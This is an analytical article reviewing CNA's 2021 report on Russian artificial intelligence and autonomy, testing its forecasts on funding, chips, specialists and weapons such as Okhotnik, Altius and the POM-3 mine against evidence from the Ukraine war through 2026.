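# CNA's 2021 Report "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia" and How the Ukraine War Tested It

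## What the 2021 report is and what it forecast

In May 2021 the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation funded by the US government, published *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), a 258-page survey of the country's civilian and military artificial intelligence (AI). It covers laws and state programmes, universities, companies, the armed forces and foreign partners. CNA wrote it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which had worked since 2018 to spread AI through the US Department of Defense. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, nine months after publication, tested forecasts that the analysts had drawn from documents, speeches and press reports.

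Jeffrey Edmonds, whose name comes first on the cover, wrote the report with Samuel Bendett, Mary Chesnut, Anya Fink, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. It came out of CNA's Russia Studies Program, so they approached AI as specialists on Russia. Bendett's (2021) briefing slides, *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, list the program's fields as Russian military technology, military capabilities, the defence industry and decision-making in a crisis. On its web page for the project, CNA calls the report the first major piece of US research on the subject.

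### How CNA made it

The work took about a year and began with a newsletter, a digest of Russian technology news that the team published every two weeks. More than twenty issues came out before the report, including the eleventh, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), published in September of that year. The issues helped the analysts work out which ministries, firms and institutes dealt with one another, and where more research was needed. For the report, they read Russian-language laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, conference proceedings and professional military journals.

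Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sources. The chapter on government relies largely on official documents and the military chapter more on Russian news reports, so the evidence is weakest in the chapter a Pentagon reader would turn to first. They also warn that many people who discuss AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it. They asked CNA's own Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to help judge technical significance, but say they did not set out to write a technical review. Because they worked from open sources, they could not check, for example, whether an air defence system contained the neural network described in a press release, and they often had to qualify claims with "purportedly".

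### What counts as AI, and what counts as autonomous

Artificial intelligence is, roughly, software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as spotting a vehicle in a photograph or transcribing speech. Russia first defined it in law in October 2019, in a national strategy that Edmonds and colleagues quote. The strategy describes AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and that matches human results at specific tasks. The definition is very broad because it also includes the networks and information systems around the software.

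Autonomy is the extent to which a machine acts without somebody directing it, and it is separate from AI. A program that sorts satellite pictures for an officer may be advanced AI with no autonomy. An old-fashioned sea mine is highly autonomous without any AI, because it explodes on its own when a hull touches it.

The report uses two definitions of weapon systems from a 2012 Pentagon directive. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if an officer chose the ship, but autonomous if the missile chose it.

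The Russian Ministry of Defense (MOD) had no equally clear line. Its online encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that can act both on its own and under an operator's control, and does not distinguish armed machines from unarmed ones. A Russian announcement of an "autonomous" vehicle could therefore mean a truck that follows a route or a gun that selects its own targets. The report's examples of autonomy are nearly as varied, and include a design for semi-autonomous dredging platforms and a program that helps engineers design aircraft turbines.

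### The "more than 150" systems

This vagueness matters for the most widely repeated number. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, JAIC's director, told National Defense magazine that CNA had identified more than 150 AI-enabled military systems in various stages of development. The American Security Council Foundation reposted the article, *Algorithmic Warfare*, in July 2021.

As a count of entries, Groen's figure matches the report's final appendix, a table with 151 rows, or 150 without the repeated entry for a sea mine named Surface. The exact number of systems is uncertain because some rows cover several models and others may overlap. For example, the authors were unsure whether two ground robots, Paladin and Udar, were the same project.

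The problem is Groen's description of the list, which omits the words "or autonomy". Edmonds and colleagues titled it as a list of systems incorporating "AI or autonomy", and they say their threshold for inclusion was low. They wanted to capture the breadth of what Russia might be doing, so they included any system that a report linked with AI or with autonomous activity.

One column of the report's 151-row table describes the AI or autonomy aspect of each system. The entry for the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone is "Tactical ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), which describes the drone's job but not any use of AI. Only about a dozen rows mention AI, neural networks or self-learning in that column. This undercounts the systems with AI because the entries are terse. For example, the row for the Surface mine mentions only autonomy, while a longer profile elsewhere in the report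 describes AI that tells one ship from another. But some entries indicate human control instead, such as those for an underwater vehicle that is "remote-operated" and a humanoid diving robot that is "tele-operated".

The list also includes non-military technology, such as a steel inspection system, a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings, a river exploration craft and a disc-shaped drone for oil and gas companies. Another entry is a family of combat drones that the aircraft maker MiG said in 2019 it was working on but had not yet shown to anyone.

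Then there is the question of how much of this existed in finished form. The authors sorted the systems into four stages. Counting each row under the first stage it names gives the following:

| Stage | What an announcement had to claim | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Work on the technology has started | 13 |
| Prototype development | A prototype is in field tests | 68 |
| Fielded prototype | A limited number are in more rigorous tests | 38 |
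| Accepted and in production | The military has accepted it and production is starting | 32 |

Roughly one in five of the projects in the appendix had reached production, and more than half had not got past a prototype in development. These stages are themselves based on announcements by manufacturers, officers and journalists. The appendix is best described as a list of about 150 Russian projects, most of them unfinished, that someone had publicly connected with AI or autonomy. The list is useful, but it does not show that Russia had 150 AI weapons.

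### Seven judgements

Apart from the catalogue, the authors made a number of judgements about Russia that later events could bear out or contradict:

1. Russia is a "relatively weak great power" in stagnation, neither rising nor declining.
2. It is not in a position to produce breakthroughs in AI.
3. It can follow closely behind and benefit from advances made elsewhere.
4. It could become a world leader in turning AI into weapons, as it did with the internet.
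5. It is good at research and prototypes and poor at mass production.
6. Its reliance on state money and state-owned companies holds back private initiative and risk-taking.
7. Partnerships with technologically mature countries will bring it some benefit.

"Weak" in the first judgement means weak compared with the United States and China. But the authors thought Western observers underrated Russia, because comparisons at market exchange rates don't reflect how cheaply it buys weapons in rubles. They estimated that the United States outspent Russia on its military by about four to one, rather than the usual figure of ten to one.

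The second and third judgements share an argument, which comes largely from a podcast interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Levine said that nearly every scientific result is a small modification of earlier work, so a major breakthrough from a laboratory outside the open scientific community would be very surprising. He also expected little from a secret crash programme, which would struggle to attract and keep the best people. If he is right, Russia cannot secretly pull ahead, but it need not fall far behind either, because its researchers can read the same papers as everyone else. The argument covers only ideas, and a country also needs chips and engineers to use them.

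Edmonds and colleagues describe a recurring production failure in which one organisation falls short on an essential component and delays everything that depends on it. Bendett discussed private initiative in a Mind Matters interview, *Samuel Bendett on AI Development in Russia* (2021). An American team with an idea can pitch it to venture capitalists who will bring it to market, but Bendett said that in Russia this kind of funding system was until recently at a very early stage or absent.

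The authors qualify both points by adding that the Russian state can set priorities and mobilise resources when its leaders care enough, in effect "coercing the system to produce outcomes". This qualification seems minor in peacetime, but in a war it could matter more than the two points it qualifies.

None of the seven forecasts comes with a probability or a deadline, and some are easier to refute than others. A Russian breakthrough would have refuted the second. The fourth refers only to "potential" and the seventh to "some benefit", so it is hard to imagine what could refute either. Even so, the fourth was the one that caught the Pentagon's attention.

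### Does the internet comparison work?

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that Russia "certainly has the potential" to lead in weaponising AI, even though it is not a leader in AI research. They reason from the example of the internet, which Russia became a leader in using as a weapon without having been a major player in the basic research that produced it.

A footnote credits the analogy to Gregory Allen, who was then chief of strategy and communications at JAIC, the office that commissioned the study. Groen, also of JAIC, used it again in the National Defense article while discussing CNA's findings. A borrowed argument can still be a good one, but its appearance in both the report and the article doesn't show that two institutions reached the same view independently.

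The analogy shows that a country can lead in attacks without leading in research, so publishing few important AI papers is a weak reason to dismiss Russia. It doesn't show that Russia is likely to lead, because that would require whatever made Russia effective online to carry over to AI.

Hacking and online propaganda need skilled people, ordinary computers and a government willing to take risks. Others have already built the network, and software costs almost nothing to copy. AI that writes propaganda or helps to break into networks would fit this pattern well. Drones that find their own targets do not fit it, because somebody has to manufacture thousands of them, each with its own processor and camera, and according to the fifth judgement Russia is bad at mass production. The fourth and fifth judgements are therefore in tension for physical weapons, and the report does not reconcile them.

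The report also contains a counterexample. Drones were another technology that Russia could have copied quickly, but its forces in Syria still had no combat drone able to strike targets and had to use crewed aircraft and artillery instead.

The report has the least evidence on cyber operations and propaganda, where the analogy is strongest, so the forecast rests mainly on the analogy. Edmonds and colleagues found much Russian writing on information warfare but rather little on how AI would be used in it. They suggest that the subject may be too technical or too secret for general discussion.

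In September 2022, seven months into the war, CNA's analysts looked back at their work in a short paper with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). They repeated that Russia was unlikely to achieve technological breakouts and was trying to take advantage of new developments, and they called the outlook for its progress "bleak". They did not repeat the forecast about leading in weaponised AI.

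### How officials and reviewers read it

Edmonds and colleagues warned against both writing Russia off in AI and fearing that it would suddenly gain a decisive new weapon. The American reaction leaned towards that fear. Andrew Eversden began an article in Air Force Times by reporting that Russia's military was more technologically advanced than the US had realised, and covered limits such as dependence on state funding further down.

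Bendett, one of the authors, told Eversden that the Russian military was trying to be flexible "in ways that we don't give them credit for". Edmonds, another author, urged the Pentagon to drop its old picture of Russians "just pounding you with artillery and tanks". Edmonds said they would still do that, but far more efficiently and with much better integrated forces. This forecast was bolder than most in the report, and the war in Ukraine would soon test it.

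Groen said it would be a grave mistake for the Pentagon to take its eyes off Russia, and pointed to the country's reforms of military research as proof that it was serious. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a Defense Department symposium in June 2021 that Russia had put enormous resources into AI, big data and software. CNA, by contrast, described state funding for AI as well below what planners had first proposed. In the National Defense article, Edmonds and Bendett talked mostly about Russia's lack of a private technology sector like America's or an equivalent to Silicon Valley.

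Hildebrandt (2021) reviewed the report in the German strategic-studies journal SIRIUS. The review is mostly summary, but Hildebrandt notes that the report relies almost entirely on open Russian sources, and that Russia's leaders usually don't reveal how far their AI-enabled systems have come. This is the most serious objection to the report's list of systems, but Hildebrandt did not develop it.

Hildebrandt's review also overstates one of the report's claims. Edmonds and colleagues described Russian speculation that AI systems linked together might one day replace people at the tactical level and somewhat above it. Hildebrandt writes that these systems are meant to replace people almost completely, up to the strategic level.

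## State plans, money, specialists and chips

Between December 2018 and August 2020, the Russian government adopted four documents on AI and digital technology. CNA compared the plans in these documents with what the state spent.

The Digital Economy program of December 2018 is the broadest of the four. It aimed to raise Russia's combined public and private spending on digital technology from 1.9 percent of GDP in 2018 to 5.1 percent in 2024. AI became one of its seven areas only in 2020. The AI roadmap of October 2019 divides the field into branches, such as computer vision and speech recognition, and gives a cost for each. The national AI strategy, from the same month, sets goals through 2030 but has no budget. The AI federal project of August 2020 added money, performance targets and a schedule to the strategy's goals.

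Sber, a state-owned bank, drafted the roadmap, the strategy and the federal project. The Russian government usually hands this kind of work to big state companies. It gave quantum computing to Rosatom, the nuclear corporation, and blockchain to Rostec, the arms conglomerate. Sber was trying to turn itself into a technology company, with businesses ranging from cloud services to online groceries. It had money to put into the work and stood to earn a great deal from it. Its head, German Gref, is a longtime ally of Vladimir Putin.

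The company that told the state how much AI would cost was also likely to profit from the spending. Smaller firms feared that state funding would favour large companies. In survey results that CNA cites, 72 percent of large companies used state support, compared with 42 percent of small ones.

### What the plans cost and who paid

The sums changed a good deal within about a year (all figures are in billions of rubles):

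| Plan | Total | State money | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, October 2019 | 392 | 57 | 15% |
| Federal project, first proposal | 128.4 | no figure | – |
| Federal project, August 2020 | about 36 | 22.5 | 63% |
| Federal project, December 2020 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 28% |

Sber's roadmap put the cost of developing AI through 2024 at 392 billion rubles, with 85 percent to come from outside the budget. The figures in the last row of the table are those that Dmitry Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister in charge of the project, reported to Putin. By then the total was 22 percent of the roadmap's, and the federal contribution had fallen by more than half. Sber would provide 55 billion rubles, or 64 percent of the new total, and about 8 percent would come from other sources. The comparison is a little rough because the roadmap also covered neurotechnologies.

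Only about 2 billion rubles of the rise from 36 billion to 86.5 billion was federal money, and Sber supplied most of the rest. In 2017 Putin had said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but three years later the federal budget's share of the country's main AI project was worth about $330 million, at the rate of roughly 75 rubles to the dollar that CNA uses for salaries.

Officials also struggled to spend the money they were allocated. They used 53.6 percent of the Digital Economy program's budget in 2019, the lowest rate of any national project, and 20.6 percent of the 2020 budget in the first nine months of that year. The pandemic partly explains the 2020 figure, but Russian commentators blamed the 2019 shortfall on poor management and the lack of an overall concept. In July 2020 Putin moved the deadline for the national goals from 2024 to 2030.

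### Why a cheap ruble doesn't help with chips

CNA's estimate that the United States outspends Russia four to one on its military is based on purchasing power. At the market exchange rate, Russia spends about $60 billion a year. After adjusting for lower Russian prices and wages, the analysts put the figure at $150–180 billion.

Adjusting for purchasing power is reasonable for a tank that Russia builds from its own steel. For AI spending, the analysts say the adjustment is most useful where a system doesn't depend on imported technology, foreign labour or foreign components. Chips don't meet that condition, because Russia's AI ran on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors, and its own electronics industry was small and concentrated on specific military products. Foreign dealers want dollars or yuan for their processors, and lower wages for Russian engineers don't reduce the price.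 For buying chips abroad, the federal project's 24.6 billion rubles were worth only $330 million. Since 2022 they have probably been worth less, because every middleman who gets around sanctions wants a cut.

Within AI, the argument should hold best for labour. Russian software developers earned about a quarter of what their American counterparts did, so the same money could hire about four times as many. But developers can emigrate, and CNA thinks the pay gap is probably the main reason they do.

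By 2021 the shortage of specialists was already severe. A senior official said Russia was short of 500,000 to 1 million IT staff. Gref said in 2019 that the country had only 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology counted 16,000 active AI researchers that year, though its figure probably includes people in neighbouring fields. In the defence industry, half of all enterprises were short of staff in 2016, and only 4 percent of specialists were under 30. Russia spent roughly 1 percent of GDP on research, a smaller share than comparable developed countries.

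### What the war took away

Before the invasion, foreign companies and universities had filled some of these gaps. Samsung and Huawei had a strong presence in Russian AI research, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had helped to establish Skolkovo, the state-backed innovation centre. In a September 2022 reflection, CNA reported that Samsung and MIT had withdrawn. Huawei had partly withdrawn too, because it feared that the United States would punish companies that kept trading with Russia, even though China had not joined the sanctions.

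Emigration also got much worse. The government offered IT workers tax exemptions and cheap mortgages, without visible results. Officials and the industry considered bringing back a Soviet rule requiring state-funded graduates to work for three years at an assigned organisation. *Russia’s Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War* (Bendett, 2022) had warned in April that sanctions and the loss of talent might hurt the high-tech economy for years.

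The "bleak" outlook in the 2022 reflection is based on these losses. CNA also expected any attempt to match the American or Chinese AI sector to take far longer than before. CNA describes the paper as its analysts' reflections, not a sourced document, and the paper doesn't give the number of specialists who left, so it is better evidence for the direction of change than for its size. The analysts foresaw that companies might cope by relying more heavily on the Russian state and buying more from China.

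### The 2024 strategy

The government revised its national AI strategy in February 2024. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Bondar (2026) interprets the new version as a retreat from competing at the frontier of AI. The strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and acknowledges that Russia has limited access to advanced computing. It focuses on applying AI, much of it developed abroad, in industry, government and defence.

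The targets for 2030 are still ambitious. Computing capacity is to grow almost fourteenfold, from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second). Companies' annual investment in AI is to rise from 123 billion to 850 billion rubles. The number of AI specialists graduating each year is to rise from 3,048 in 2022 to 15,500, which would require growth of about 23 percent a year for eight years.

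The graduate target depends heavily on who counts as an AI specialist. The 2021 report cites 18,300 graduates in AI-related subjects in 2019, already above the 2030 goal of 15,500. Only about 2,000 of them came from the top AI universities. The new baseline must use a narrower definition than the one behind the 18,300 figure, and a ministry could reach the goal quickly by widening it again.

Computing power is harder to reclassify, and Russia's looks weak. *消失的大国* ("The Vanished Great Power", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Russia's leading supercomputers, which belong to Sber and the internet company Yandex. All of them predate the main expansion of sanctions and run largely on Nvidia chips, and the best has dropped out of the world's top 100. That ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, so a secret one would not appear. But one exaflop for an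 entire country is modest next to the clusters of several hundred thousand chips that, according to the commentary, the American and Chinese tech giants run.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex. The industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). On 26 November Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as the bottlenecks of the technological race, the Russian state news site Вести.ru reported in *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ*. He was describing the race in general, but all three apply to Russia. In the same speech he proposed extending the AI strategy to 2036 and adopting a national action plan. The proposal does not formally cancel the 2030 targets, but it resembles what happened to the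 2024 deadlines.

The state has kept adding bodies to manage AI. The government opened a National AI Center in September 2022, a month after the MOD announced its own AI department. In November 2025 Putin called for a National Headquarters to coordinate AI across regions and industries, saying that existing working groups lacked the administrative authority. In February 2026 he created a presidential commission, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of Yandex. Its remit ranges from Russian language models to electronic components and power supply. By September, Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) was describing a new AI law that puts domestic models under state control. More central authority may help with the unspent budgets, but it is less clear how it would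 help Russia produce chips.

### Models from abroad

Bondar finds that Russian developers build applications for the government and the military on open-weight Western models, such as Llama and Mistral, and on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. This spares Russian developers the most expensive step, training a large model from scratch.

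The use of adapted Chinese models is also hard to reconcile with official policy. In November 2025 Putin insisted that public administration, the security services and defence must rely exclusively on AI developed in Russia. A Chinese model adapted in Moscow meets that requirement only if it counts as Russian.

Russia is still building its own large language models, notably Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports that a recent YandexGPT matched high-end commercial models on more than 60 percent of Russian-language tasks in Yandex's internal tests. That is respectable for a local product, but a company's own tests in its home language are a weak measure of how far its model trails the leaders.

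### Whose chips are in the drones

Ukraine recovers Russian weapons and takes them apart, which provides physical evidence of Russia's dependence on foreign parts. Ukrainian military intelligence publishes a database of the foreign parts it finds, which held more than 5,350 components in January 2026. Bondar kept only the drone components of the kinds that onboard AI needs. This left 705 components: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Bondar sorted these by the country where each manufacturer has its headquarters.

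American companies made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors, or about 56 percent of all the components. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies made about 16 percent of the sensors but under 9 percent of all the components.

The count is good evidence about whose products Russia has failed to replace. Russian drones still carried American processors after more than a decade of import substitution, the policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products. The count is weaker evidence about AI, because the 465 processors include every one that could in theory run AI software, whether or not it did, and a cheap memory chip counts as much as a powerful processor. Recovered drones are also not a random sample of production.

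The count doesn't show how the parts got to Russia. An American company may have its chip made in Asia and sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a trader in Hong Kong, who ships it to Russia. The CSIS table lists that chip as American. It doesn't record who sold the chip last, or whether it left the manufacturer before or after the sanctions.

Bondar argues that the figures complicate the common view of China as the main supplier of Russian drone parts. That is true if "supplier" means the manufacturer, but the same study identifies China as the main channel through which restricted components reach Russia, with shipments from China and Hong Kong rising as direct Western exports fell. India was the second-largest source of restricted technology in 2024. Its exports included servers with about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of which went through a pharmaceutical company. This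 trade was worth nearly as much as the entire federal contribution to the AI project of 2020.

More recent accounts suggest that foreign chips still reach Russia. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) describes a Russian drone used in July 2026 that carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer Russia isn't supposed to be able to buy. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study published that October, looked at 106 Russian AI companies. It found that the industry still depended on imported semiconductors and that most of the companies were not under sanctions.

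### How close a follower?

In 2021 CNA forecast that Russia could "follow closely behind and benefit from global advances in AI". The prediction that Russia could benefit from global advances has held up well. CNA supported its forecast by quoting Sergey Levine's remark that the ideas in AI are "all in the air". Developers who publish open-weight models share the result of a training run as well as the idea, so Russia can use that result without the data centre that produced it.

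The word "closely" is harder to defend. Russia is a laggard in large general models, as Dubow (2026) says in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, and its stock of computing power gives little reason to expect it to catch up. Dubow also argues that Russia is becoming a leader in narrow military uses of machine learning. Both can be true because the software that lets a drone recognise vehicles can run on a small commercial computer, while a frontier model needs the chips, electricity and specialists that Russia lacks.

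How far Russia lags also depends on decisions made in other countries. If Western and Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or China closed the trade in chips, Russia would fall further behind. The 2021 forecast largely assumed that Russia would have access to foreign advances. Since 2022 Russia has kept much of that access, but mostly through intermediaries and models published by foreign developers, neither of which it controls.

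## The weapons and command systems the report listed, and what became of them

The Soviet army could bring enormous firepower to a battle but had trouble finding the enemy. Russian reconnaissance performed badly again in the 2008 war with Georgia. CNA attributes the Russian military's interest in AI partly to this weakness, and partly to fear of an American air attack and a wish to lose fewer soldiers.

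### Why the military wanted AI

Russian strategists want "information dominance on the battlefield", which means collecting and using information faster than the opponent while disrupting the opponent's command. They borrowed much of the idea from American writing on "network-centric warfare", in which a single network connects everyone from the individual soldier to the high command. Drones, radars and satellites feed such a network far more data than a headquarters can read, and AI was supposed to sort it.

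Russia feared attack because its officers had seen American forces use salvos of long-range precision weapons to cripple opponents early in the wars in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Afghanistan. Russia had no comparable strike force, so it invested heavily in air defence. A defender must track many missiles at once, flying at different speeds and heights, and hypersonic weapons leave even less time to react. Some Russian strategists concluded that only AI could respond quickly enough.

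Moscow also fears that the United States could strike first, destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces, and then use missile defences to stop the few warheads Russia managed to launch in reply. CNA calls Moscow's estimates of American capabilities "hyperbolic", but the fear still influenced Russian military plans, including one to add AI to early-warning radars so that they could assess incoming missiles better. Russian reporting on the plan stressed that no part of the system would "think" on its own.

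Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, argued in 2021 that losing a robot is no problem because human lives have been saved. He also mentioned demography, since Russia has fewer and fewer young people to recruit. The head of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's counterpart to the US research agency DARPA, predicted in 2016 that soldiers would gradually become operators and move away from the front.

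Progress towards these goals is weak evidence that the AI worked, because none of them strictly requires AI. A remotely driven robot keeps its driver out of danger without machine learning, and a good radio network helps a commander see the battle even if it runs only conventional software.

### From sensor to shot

The military's main tool for information dominance was the automated control system, a family of software and networks that collect and share battlefield data. A strike that uses it goes roughly like this:

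1. A drone, radar or scout finds a target and reports its position.
2. The report enters a shared network, where headquarters and firing units can see it.
3. Software helps to match the target with a suitable weapon that is within range.
4. A commander decides whether to attack, and the chosen unit fires.

Conventional software can do much of the third step, even though it is the obvious place for AI. A program can compare the distance to a target with the range of each available gun and rule out the ones that can't reach it. Programmers have written software like this for decades. Machine learning would help more with recognising the target, or with choosing among hundreds of targets when information about them is incomplete.

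CNA describes two exercises from 2019. In the Caspian exercise, air, land and naval forces shared a single information network. Crews entered detected targets in real time, and commanders chose the method of attack according to the type of target. The Russian press reported that the control system had "AI elements".

The Crimean exercise, in June, simulated a sudden attack by 70 cruise missiles. An automated control system linked long-range S-400 and short-range Pantsir air defence systems with radar units, aircraft and the Black Sea forces. The officers in charge said they were applying lessons from Syria. In another drill that year, software that the press also called AI monitored the airspace from a radar base, assigned threats to air defence units and sent Russian aircraft the direction of the attack.

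The exercises demonstrated data-sharing between branches of the armed forces that had often struggled to work together. That is a real achievement, though simulated missiles are an easy test for a network that an enemy would try to jam and bomb. The use of AI was only a claim in the press. The MOD had only planned a system that would find targets and distribute missile strikes without human intervention, and CNA states that human operators were still running the control system in 2021.

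The supporting technology was unfinished too. In 2019 the head of the MOD's information systems department said the military was still moving to cloud computing and developing tools to search large amounts of unstructured data. The army was still equipping units with Akatsiya-M, the system meant to give commanders a live picture of the battle.

The war was a harder test of the network. In its September 2022 reflection, CNA judged that reconnaissance drones had let Russian forces link sensors to artillery and missiles "with some effectiveness". This partly supports Edmonds's 2021 forecast that Russian forces would be better integrated than Americans expected. But in April 2026, Bondar found that Russia had still not achieved its long-promised autonomy across the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. Bondar places Russia's progress at the tactical level, in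 individual drones and pieces of battlefield software.

### A database for predicting wars

The National Defense Management Center in Moscow, which opened in December 2014, is at the top of the command system. It monitors Russian forces around the clock and has a section that controls the nuclear arsenal. It also checks on arms manufacturers through 700 cameras at 500 sites. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said that its computers could process the equivalent of 50 Lenin Libraries per second. The Lenin Library is the Russian state library and has 17.5 million books.

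In December 2019 Shoigu said that Russia had also created a system to predict armed conflicts. For NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, for example, analysts would enter how many ships, aircraft carriers, planes and missiles took part, what time of day they struck and what happened. If a similar force later gathered near another country, the system would act as an "alarm clock" and warn that the same thing might happen there. Shoigu said it would also recommend a response based on past mistakes.

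Comparing a new situation with past ones is a sensible way to produce a warning, but there have been few campaigns like the one in Yugoslavia, so the software has few examples to learn from. Fleets also gather for exercises, or to put pressure on a government, far more often than they start a war. A system that mainly counts ships and planes would either raise many false alarms or need information about political intentions, which is much harder to put in a database.

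CNA compares Shoigu's system with KAIROS, a DARPA project that tries to teach software the typical order in which complex events unfold. Earlier systems of that kind either failed to match their patterns to real events or needed too much manual training to be practical. CNA found little about how the Russian system coded old conflicts or learned from mistakes. Shoigu's description is therefore evidence of what the MOD wanted and said it had built, but not of how good the forecasts were.

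### What happened to eight of the systems

Officials gave dates for only some of the weapons in CNA's report. The table lists the 2021 claims alongside later evidence about each system or, if there is none, about systems of the same type.

| System | Claim in 2021 | Official date | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okhotnik, a 20-tonne stealth combat drone | Would fly with the Su-57 fighter, whose pilot would command it | Deliveries from 2024 | A Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine in October 2024 |
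| Altius, a long-range combat drone | Would plan its own route and attack without an operator | Production from 2021 | CNA reported a significant lack of long-range combat drones in 2022 |
| Marker, an experimental ground robot | Would use neural networks and carry out tasks far from its operator | – | Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, said in February 2023 that four had reached the Donbas |
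| Uran-9, an armed ground robot | Was in production after trials in Syria | – | CNA reported a lack of combat ground robots in Ukraine in 2022 |
| Bylina, an electronic warfare command system | Could identify and jam enemy signals without an operator | All electronic warfare brigades by 2025 | CNA had identified no Russian use of AI in the war by September 2022 |
| Pantsir, an air defence system | Could rank targets by danger and recommend how to destroy them | Already in production | Russia has used it throughout the war, but the 2022 finding on AI applies here too |
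| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Would navigate autonomously | – | Putin announced a test under nuclear power in October 2025 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Would guide itself on very long flights | – | Russia announced a 14,000 km test flight in October 2025 |

These isolated pieces of evidence don't settle whether the Okhotnik entered regular service, Altius went into full production, or Bylina reached every brigade on time.

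Officials made their most precise promise about the Okhotnik drone. In April 2021 a senior official of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees weapons programmes, said that troops would start receiving it in 2024. The MOD also claimed that Okhotniks paired with Su-57s could replace whole squadrons of crewed aircraft. At least one Okhotnik was flying near the front in October 2024, when a Russian fighter shot it down. The usual explanation is that its operators had lost control and the fighter destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, though the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held territory. If that explanation is right, the aircraft still depended heavily on its link to the ground.

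Altius, in development since 2011, was meant to stay in the air for 24 to 48 hours, carry up to a ton of weapons and find its own way around air defences. But CNA noted that operators controlled Russia's existing military drones at every stage of flight, so the designers of Altius were promising a large advance in autonomy.

Bylina's status was unclear even in 2021. The system consists of five trucks that are supposed to link up with other jamming units, tell friendly signals from enemy ones and decide what to jam. According to CNA's profile, it passed formal tests in 2017 and the military began fielding it in 2018, but CNA's appendix lists it as a fielded prototype headed for "possible" larger production. A goal of equipping every brigade by 2025 was ambitious for a system at that stage.

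Marker is harder to call a failure, because the Advanced Research Foundation built it as a test bed for machine vision, navigation and coordination between robots. It can succeed without going into production if its technology ends up in other machines. Rogozin's four robots are poor evidence of whether Marker has succeeded. Their arrival in the Donbas doesn't mean they fought there, and Rogozin was one of the project's loudest promoters.

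Progress on Poseidon and Burevestnik is weak evidence of progress in AI. CNA could not establish what machine learning Poseidon might contain, and pointed out that planning a path across an open ocean is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the sea floor. A missile like Burevestnik that circles over water for a long time has no landmarks to steer by. A 14,000 km flight would suggest that its engineers found some way to navigate, but that way needn't involve AI. Both tests came more than seven years after Putin presented the weapons in March 2018, and a tested weapon is still some way from entering service.

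### The POM-3 mine

The POM-3 "Medallion" anti-personnel mine shows how simple the technology behind an AI claim could be. Its seismic sensor goes into the ground and picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares the vibrations with stored patterns. If the algorithm classifies the person as a threat within range, the mine launches its warhead to a height of 1 to 1.5 metres, where it explodes. The reported kill radius is 12 metres.

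The head of the institute that designed the mine said it could distinguish a soldier from a civilian such as a farmer. The idea is that a soldier carrying equipment walks differently. CNA was sceptical because weapons that react to signatures are old technology. Sea mines, for instance, have long used recordings of the sounds ships make. CNA also thought it unclear what assumptions would have to be built into the mine for it to identify a whole class of people.

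Even a perfect reading of someone's footsteps would reveal only weight and gait, which don't determine whether the person is a combatant. A farmer carrying a heavy sack may walk more like a loaded soldier than a soldier without a pack does. Before believing the designer's claim, a reader would want to know how often the mine mistook civilians for soldiers in tests, on different soils and with different loads. The press reports offered only a description of the sensor and the word of the man whose institute built it, but that was enough to meet the low threshold for CNA's appendix.

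### The first seven months of the war

Before the war, Russia had strongly emphasized AI for decision-making and data analysis. In September 2022, CNA reported that no use of AI or machine learning in Russian military activity in Ukraine had been identified in open sources.

The analysts added that AI is hard to spot because it usually has no visible signs. A photograph of a drone doesn't show whether its software recognises tanks, and a headquarters that uses AI to sort intelligence looks like any other. So the finding is strong evidence against large claims, such as a battlefield run by AI, but much weaker evidence against small uses inside existing systems.

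Robots are easier to see, and CNA found no autonomous vessels or combat ground robots in Ukraine, only "piecemeal" use of demining robots. In April 2021 the army's chief of staff had briefed Shoigu on the first unit armed with strike robots, but seventeen months later such robots were absent from Russia's largest war in decades. Perhaps commanders were keeping a few expensive machines out of danger, but that would defeat the purpose of the robots, which is to take risks in place of soldiers.

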